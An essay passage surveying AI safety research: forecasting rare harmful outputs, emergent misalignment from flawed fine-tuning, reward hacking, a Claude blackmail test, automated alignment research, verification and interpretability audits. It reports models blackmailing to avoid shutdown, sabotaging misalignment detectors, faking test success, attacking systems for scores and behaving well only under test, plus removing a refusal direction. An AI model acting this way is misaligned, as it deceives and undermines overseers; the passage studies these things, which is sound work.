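Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small sample. A test usually records only whether a reply was harmful, but a model's replies vary, and a prompt that it refuses in one test may get a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many replies or, for one particular sentence, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. These probabilities show how close each prompt came to producing a harmful reply, even if none did.

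They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, −ln p gets smaller as p gets larger. For the most dangerous prompts, −ln p tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has −ln p = 12, so it succeeds about six times in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has −ln p = 9, or about one success in 8,100. Ten times as many prompts has multiplied −ln p by 9/12, or 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 6.75 for the worst prompt in 10,000, which is one success in about 850. Another tenfold step gives 5.06 for the worst in 100,000, or one in about 160. A tester who had tried only 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful reply could therefore forecast that a deployment with 100,000 would contain one that works fairly often.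 Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores instead of relying on two, as this example does.

They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

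A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the experiments were easier for the method than real use would be. Most of them measured the probability of a single sentence, such as a statement of which household products produce a toxic gas. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample. The sample and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, so there was no distribution shift. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers will change their prompts in response to the model.

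Sampling enough replies to measure such small probabilities can take a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, which produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 replies, none of them harmful, just to show that the probability was no higher than that.

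In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues under harder conditions. They took WildChat prompts labeled as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was off by a factor of about 60. Eleven errors in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, although an offensive first word is a mild failure and the largest of these models was small by the standards of 2026.

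Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. The forecast assumes that the worst prompts in deployment will be more extreme examples of the kinds already in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of an entirely different kind, perhaps written in a code the model understands, and the model nearly always complies with it. A sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of these. The line through its highest scores then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast will be far too low however carefully someone fits the line. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for a given substance from the same instruction, so they may have had few prompts of a different kind.

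If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that looks only at common prompts can forecast the rare behaviour well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until its rare failures follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that alters the model as little as possible typically cut the forecast's squared error to about a third of its previous value. They warn that the model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by putting the offensive word later in the reply, and they recommend checking it with measurements not used in the training.

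## What controlled experiments and theory can establish

An experimenter can deliberately introduce a suspected cause of a rare failure and see whether the failure follows, rather than waiting for it to turn up in ordinary use.

The file-tidying assistant's log couldn't show whether its training caused the unwanted deletions. To find out, the team could train two copies from the same starting point, on the same examples, and reward only one for emptier folders. If that copy deletes wanted files in 40 of 1,000 test runs and the other does so in 5, the reward probably caused the extra deletions.

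It is probably to blame, but the team can't be sure, because training involves chance and two runs of the same recipe can produce rather different models. The team should therefore train several copies of each kind and make sure that nothing else differs between the two groups. If one group also trained for longer, the longer training might have caused the extra deletions.

### Six thousand flawed programs

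Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short extra round of training on 6,000 coding exercises. Each exercise paired an ordinary request for code with a program that had an undisclosed security hole (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*).

The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, the model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions, and the original model never did. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

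Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and one on insecure code framed as educational. Neither became broadly misaligned, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes. The secure-code model rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on code would have caused the misalignment. The educational model suggests that flawed code isn't enough either, and that it matters whether the assistant secretly gives the flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it. Someone reading usage logs might have seen a model write insecure code and give vicious advice, but couldn't have learned from the logs that training on the code had caused the advice.

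*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with code and eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind of advice, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, one version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, so a model can become misaligned without copying examples that a malicious author might have written.

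### How far the effect carries over

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its rate varies widely. Drake and Eberstadt followed Betley's recipe on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, close to the 4.7% Betley had reported for that model and far below the 20% reported for GPT-4o. They then used the same flawed code to train a related model in two ways. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, produced misalignment in 3.4% of answers, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

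The format of the training examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and the advice versions caused more misalignment than the code versions. Before any harmful training, the team could also predict which prompts would bring out the worst answers by measuring how close each prompt was to the training data in the original model's activations. The average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73. Scientific understanding should support this kind of prediction, although the team tested it only on fine-tuning of this sort.

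Some results have turned out to be artefacts of the experiment's design. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples could completely suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in a model that had learned risky financial advice. But the safe answers they used were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. Their finding doesn't overturn Wang's, because they used a different model and different data, but it shows how easily researchers can change two things at once in an experiment.

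The usual measurement is also crude, since many studies ask fewer than ten questions and report a single percentage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 training sets on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the training topic, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is only doing what it learned when it gives more. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, while the matched controls hardly changed. These results support Betley's basic finding, but a developer shouldn't use his 20% as a forecast for another model.

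### Cheating in Anthropic's own training tasks

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples themselves. In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether a model could become misaligned through training that a developer might run anyway.

Researchers made sure that a model knew some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on invented documents about the tricks or by describing them in its prompt. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that makes the grader think every test has passed. They then ran RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. CyberScoop quotes the researchers' list of effects, which includes cooperating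 with hackers, framing colleagues and disrupting monitors. When the researchers had the model write code for their own project, it deliberately weakened a tool for detecting misalignment about 12% of the time.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that after ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming, which would make the problem harder to notice.

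Inoculation prompting, which meant changing the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, worked much better. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. In Betley's educational control, a harmless reason for the same sort of behaviour also stopped it from spreading.

Inoculation may work because the model comes to believe that cheating is compatible with being well behaved. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this explanation. Prompts that presented cheating as aligned behaviour reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then taught another model the same belief through synthetic documents. It professed the belief when asked directly and defended it in debate, but this didn't protect it from becoming misaligned. So either the belief was too shallow or the prompts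 work in some other way.

Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, a model can pass standard tests but still misbehave when something in the context triggers it.

### Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result

Outsiders can't rerun the study exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably but became misaligned only sometimes.

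One of their worst models, a version of Olmo-7B, averaged 12.8% across six misalignment tests. It framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test and averaged about 2.4% on the other five. A second model trained with the same recipe framed the colleague 39% of the time. The team also had a good control, a model given the same RL with the loopholes closed, and it too became slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on documents about cheating raised misalignment before any RL, a result Anthropic had not found.

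Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) came closer to a failed replication in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. They didn't tell Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b about any tricks, but both models discovered some during RL. GPT-OSS at one point replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models came to cheat habitually, yet they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Strict instructions never to cheat made no difference.

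Both models can become misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them using Betley's method. The researchers suggest that a model may come to see itself as a cheater if one or two tricks always work, but may only learn the tricks if it needs many of them. Alternatively, documents about "reward hacking" may teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. They concede that their RL may have been too weak.

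Anthropic has since run a version closer to ordinary training. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems without permission to get a better score, which the starting model never did. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy.

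This result is closer to Yudelson and Ivanov's than to the 2025 study's, since in both cases training made the model pursue high scores without making it generally malicious. The evidence that cheating in training can teach a model to go to great lengths for a score now seems stronger than the evidence that it makes the model broadly malicious. But comparing a model with its own starting point can't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of so much extra RL. Golechha and colleagues ran a better test by closing the loopholes in an otherwise identical run.

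### Artificial failures and natural ones

Critics can object that all these researchers set out to produce a misaligned model. They chose harmful data, or tasks they knew to be broken, and stopped when they had something to report. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's study says several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment through RL failed before Anthropic's succeeded. If so, broad misalignment happens less easily than the published cases suggest.

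Wang and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. Natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment.

The usual reply is that an experiment only has to show that a mechanism exists, and developers can then look for it in real training. Golechha and colleagues compare such models to the animals that biologists study in place of people. They argue that the comparison is more useful when the model's training resembles training that could happen in practice. Some of the conditions in these experiments are plausible. *Countdown-Code* found that if 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, models learned to cheat, and later RL amplified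 the behavior.

OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. But in another comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's study, a member of OpenAI's team says they ran some of Anthropic's tests on a model during training and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful cheating had been very rare in that training, so the model may have had little cheating to generalise from.

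I think the reply justifies running these experiments, because it gives developers a specific thing to check that they would otherwise have had to notice by luck. It doesn't establish how often the mechanism operates.

### Experiments that changed how Claude is trained

The clearest case of an experiment affecting a deployed model began with a test in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic didn't know why. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from other training. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned about AIs from stories in pre-training.

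Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, while the test had Claude acting on its own with software tools. When they added tool descriptions to the safety exercises, the misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. They also compared different sets of extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4, using the average of three tests that tempt the model to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone.

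| Extra training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar temptations, which the AI resists | 15% |
| The same kind of temptations, with the AI also explaining its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the improved kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row has the most useful result. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it, which was nothing like the test. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely imitated the test, and it did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at Sonnet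 4.5's blackmail score would have wrongly concluded that training had fixed its misbehavior.

Anthropic says it has used these methods, along with more routine changes, to improve its models since Opus 4.5, so nobody can credit the experiments with all of the improvement. Anthropic has also confirmed using inoculation prompting to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. After its models attacked real systems in 2026, the company said it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. Nearly all of this evidence is Anthropic's own account of its models.

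### Automated researchers

If experiments take little enough time and compute, a developer can try hundreds of remedies without knowing which will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do this for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents worked alone and in teams of five. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

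For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one of them. Shares of 90%, 90% and 5% have an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of 34%, so a method that achieves 40% on all three would score higher. The evaluators rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark secret.

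The best methods improved scores on the secret benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and for all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky, while the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

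In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65% after about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These experiments show that certain remedies work on certain tests, but nobody has to know why they work. The same is true of correcting a deployed product, except that in the experiments no users are harmed while the agents learn. The experiments are also similarly limited to failures that someone has measured, because the agents work by improving a score. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the remedies survive extensive RL on other tasks.

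### What scaling laws predict

Theory might let developers predict a model's behaviour without first having to build the model. Scaling laws are its most successful product so far, although they are really regularities that researchers found by experiment. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token of a text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted this formula, in which N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

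loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other two shrink as the model and its training data grow. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly as much computation. DeepMind built that model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Other researchers have disputed the exact constants, but developers still use curves of this kind to plan training runs.

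The formula leaves out nearly everything that matters for safety. Loss is an average over all text, so a failure in one reply out of 100,000 barely affects it. The formula also includes the amount of data but not its content, so it would give the same result for Betley's insecure code and an equally long set of secure programs.

### The state of learning theory

A mathematical theory of deep learning would ideally start from the data and the training method and derive what the model will do. Classical learning theory has a more modest aim, which is to limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose training selects one of K possible models, using n independent examples. With 95% probability, the error rate on new examples exceeds the training error rate by no more than

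√[(ln K + ln 40) / 2n]

This works well for simple models. But a network with 32 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 512 billion possible settings, which makes ln K about 355 billion. With 6,000 examples, the formula gives an upper bound of about 5,400 on the rise in the error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

In practice, large networks do much better than such bounds suggest. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed why counting possible models can't explain this. The researchers gave images random labels and found that standard networks could memorise them all. The same networks generalise well when the labels are correct, so the explanation has to involve the data and the training process as well as the network's size.

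Theorists have made progress since then. They can analyse training exactly for some idealised networks, such as infinitely wide ones, but in the best-understood version the network's internal representations hardly change during training, unlike those of real networks. Newer bounds on error rely on the compressibility of some trained networks and are meaningful even for certain language models. But they still concern average error on data like the training data, and safety problems often arise through distribution shift, when the data is different. Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens, and no existing theory would have led anyone to expect it from training on 6,000 flawed programs.

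### Proofs about systems in the world

Another approach is to let a network act only when there is a proof that the action is safe, which avoids having to predict what the network will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what this requires. Somebody has to write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right. The AI can write the proof, because a small, simple program can check it and nobody has to trust the AI.

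Unlike testing, a proof covers every case that its model of the world allows. Researchers have proved properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but those networks had about 300 units each and took five numbers as input. The researchers could state what the networks must do because the inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for giving good advice about a divorce.

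The main difficulty is that the proof doesn't cover ways in which the world differs from the model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a billion if the world model is adequate, and there is a 1% chance that it isn't. The overall chance of disaster could then be as high as about 1%, and a stricter proof would hardly reduce it. The software requirements for the Mars Polar Lander, for example, didn't mention the false signal from its legs, so engineers could have proved that the software met the requirements and still lost the spacecraft.

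The record of verified software supports both sides. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and its designers proved most of it correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. The testers found mistranslations in every other compiler, but in about six years of computing time they found none in the verified parts of CompCert's latest version. An earlier version of CompCert produced faulty code because its formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number.

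Proponents answer that a world model can be incomplete and still be good enough if its assumptions are cautious. For example, engineers can prove that a factory robot won't hit anyone without predicting where people will walk. They can assume that a person might move in any direction at up to some generous speed, and prove that the robot stops in time in every such case. Specialists can inspect these assumptions, which they can't do with a network's weights. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the world model and hand control to a simple backup if they don't match.

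This works well for robots, power grids and other systems where engineers can list the dangerous states and a safe backup exists, but much less well for a general-purpose assistant. To prove that an email is harmless, the world model would have to include the web page it links to and how the recipient will react. With a sufficiently cautious world model, the assistant would be provably safe but unable to email anyone.

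## What study of a model's internals can establish

Nobody can check a network by reading its weights, but its developer can record every number it computes while producing a reply. This gives the developer far more evidence about the reply than its reader has. Most of that evidence is useless until somebody works out what the numbers represent. Researchers disagree about how much of it they will ever decode, and about whether decoding it would make models safer.

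### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. The numbers are unlabeled, and most don't correspond to anything simple. One of them might be high in French text, in recipes and inside brackets, for example.

Suppose a developer wants to catch the chatbot that falsely claims to have searched the web, and uses the log to label a few thousand replies containing "I searched the web" as true or false. The developer then runs these replies through the model again and records the activations at the end of that phrase. Imagine that each list has only three numbers, with these averages:

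| Replies | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| True claims | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

The developer can use the differences as the weights of an activation probe, a small classifier that uses activations to detect a chosen property. To score a new reply, the developer multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. A reply with activations of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 1.32 + 0 − 0.08 = 1.24. The average true claim scores 0.04 and the average false claim 1.64, so a threshold halfway between them, at 0.84, would flag this reply.

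Developers usually use a program to adjust the probe's weights to minimize mistakes on the labelled examples, then test the probe on new examples. Running the probe takes very little compute. A probe that uses 5,000 activations needs 5,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs tens of billions to produce the token.

This probe would be pointless, because the log already shows whether a search ran. Probes are more useful for properties that no log records, such as whether a user wants code in order to attack somebody. Those properties are also much harder to label, and the probe learns any mistakes in its labels.

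### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this limit. They are based on the idea that a model represents many more concepts than it has activations by letting the patterns for different concepts overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from those features. Its training minimises

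rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The rebuilding error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises using many features at once.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which are 3 and 4 for some token. If the autoencoder has one feature for the pattern (1, 0) and another for (0, 1), it can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, which sum to 7. If it also has a feature for the pattern (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild them exactly with that feature alone, at a strength of 5. Training favours the single feature because 5 is less than 7.

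The choice depended on the penalty. The calculation did not show whether the model itself treats (3, 4) as one thing or two, so the features are only candidates. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest and looking for what they have in common, so the name is also a guess.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, discusses several other faults. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. The last fault is worrying if the features are supposed to be parts of the model, because the model hasn't changed.

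### Telling a cause from a correlation

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. If a probe is trained to detect a chatbot's false claims, and most of those claims concern train timetables, it may be detecting mentions of trains instead. Testing it on other subjects would expose that mistake. But even a probe that works on every subject might be reading a by-product of the behaviour rather than a cause of it.

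Researchers can test whether a pattern of activations causes a behaviour by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusals in 2024. They compared the activations of open chat models on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction, a pattern of activations that they could add or remove. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more.

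That is good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusals. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request, or why training produced a mechanism that is so easy to switch off. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour. Careful experiments include changes of the same size in random directions for comparison. The result is at least as useful to attackers as to developers, because anyone with a model's published weights can use it to remove the refusals.

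Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can locate a pattern and establish its effects without being able to say what it represents. They suspect that models use some distinctions for which people have no concept. Their formal argument shows only that such distinctions are possible, and they accept that experiments must settle whether trained models use them.

### Why behaviour might not be enough

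Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped developers could train a model in the usual way and then scan it for tendencies to lie or seek power, much as a doctor uses an MRI scan to check whether a treatment has worked. He thought reliable scans might take five to ten years, while AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted interpretability research to speed up, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

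An assistant that is always honest and one that is honest only when it might get caught will behave identically in any test that the second recognises as a test, so running more tests of that kind won't distinguish them. But they would behave differently in some other situation, so their weights must differ, and inspecting their internals could in principle reveal how.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow that interpretability can establish alignment. A scan that finds no hidden aim is reassuring only if it would have found one if one existed, and nobody can yet say how often it would. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar point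 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), and favours using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

Behavioural tests can also improve. The argument is weaker against tests that replay conversations a model can't tell from real ones than against tests full of exam-style questions.

As for Amodei's deadline, Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether current methods suited the failures for which behavioural tests work poorly.

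### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can estimate how often a scan works by hiding an aim in a model and asking other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment at Anthropic.

The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's outputs during RL. For example, a document might describe these graders giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the biases. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the grader, rather than a set of separate habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim.

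Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer can, and did not find it.

This result supports giving auditors more access. It is less clear how strongly it supports interpretability, because the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, the fourth team had neither, and the experiment didn't separate the two advantages. Searching the training data may turn up thousands of documents about the biases of reward models, which is a strong hint. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show whether they needed them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, critics complained that the sparse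 autoencoders had served largely as a search engine for incriminating training data.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, addresses part of that complaint. It turns activations into a description in ordinary words, then tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have preserved most of the information. On an automated auditing benchmark, AI agents with this tool traced a model's misbehaviour to the same sort of planted aim without seeing any training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders failed, as did agents that could only talk to the model.

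The descriptions contain invented details, so an auditor should trust recurring themes more than any single statement. Generating hundreds of tokens to explain a single activation list also takes a lot of compute. The newsletter recommends using the tool to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means.

In all of these audits, the investigators had the advantage of knowing there was something to find, which they would not have in the real task. The aim also came from a large body of documents on a single theme. An aim that a model picked up by accident from many kinds of training might be harder to detect.

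### Internals in safety reports

Anthropic has used similar methods on models it was about to release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, discusses evaluation awareness. The model behaved very well in alignment tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations associated with fake or suspicious situations, and these had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

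Here an intervention on activations showed that the model's good scores depended partly on its recognising the tests, which the scores alone could not reveal. The intervention can't give the exact rate of misbehaviour in real use, because a model with some of its representations suppressed isn't quite the model that customers get.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper that seeks a more general way to study a model's internals. According to Pierucci and colleagues, its method, the Jacobian lens, picks out patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space and describe it as a form of global workspace, a term from a theory of the human mind in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once.

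J-space appeals to auditors because it contains what the model could talk about, whether or not it does. If a model were considering a lie, an auditor might see it there before the model wrote a word. But J-space is only part of the model's activity. A tendency that shapes the model's choices without ever coming close to being put into words could lie outside it, so an auditor could find nothing wrong in J-space and still miss that tendency. The comparison with a workspace also doesn't settle whether the model is conscious, but the safety application doesn't require an answer.

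### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained some probes on the autoencoders' features and others directly on the model's activations.

The ordinary probes performed almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes limited to a few features could match them on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because if a feature corresponds to a concept such as harmful intent, a probe that relies on it should handle distribution shift better than one that can use any chance correlation in the data. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed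 the gap but did not close it. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly at steering, which means changing what a model writes, for instance by making it mention a certain subject. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods. The comparison is fair because a developer who wants a politer chatbot doesn't care how the politeness comes about. However, researchers can't learn from steering with a prompt which internal pattern produced the change, so the result is only weak evidence about how useful interventions are for finding causes.

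Another objection, which would apply even if the tools worked perfectly, is that knowing how something works doesn't necessarily tell anyone how to make a better one. Physicists have had a good theory of ordinary superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, since 1957. The theory didn't lead them to the ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Two researchers discovered those in 1986 by trying out materials, and physicists still haven't agreed on how they work. Similarly, developers might have a complete account of why a network deceives people and still not know how to train one that doesn't.

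A complete account of a network may also include much that is irrelevant to safety. Sometimes the useful explanation is at another level, such as the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap in Claude's safety training by comparing training sets, and then reduced its blackmail.

Understanding a model is useful even if it reveals a problem that nobody knows how to fix. If a scan of a model's internals had shown in advance that the model was dishonest, its developer could have held it back without knowing how to repair it.

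### The pragmatic turn and its critics

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead start from a problem that matters for safe AI, choose a task on which progress is measurable, and try simple methods before complicated ones. For example, if asking the model a question works as well as using a sparse autoencoder, they would just ask. The suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the kind of result they have in mind, because researchers used a fairly simple technique to answer a question that mattered for a release.

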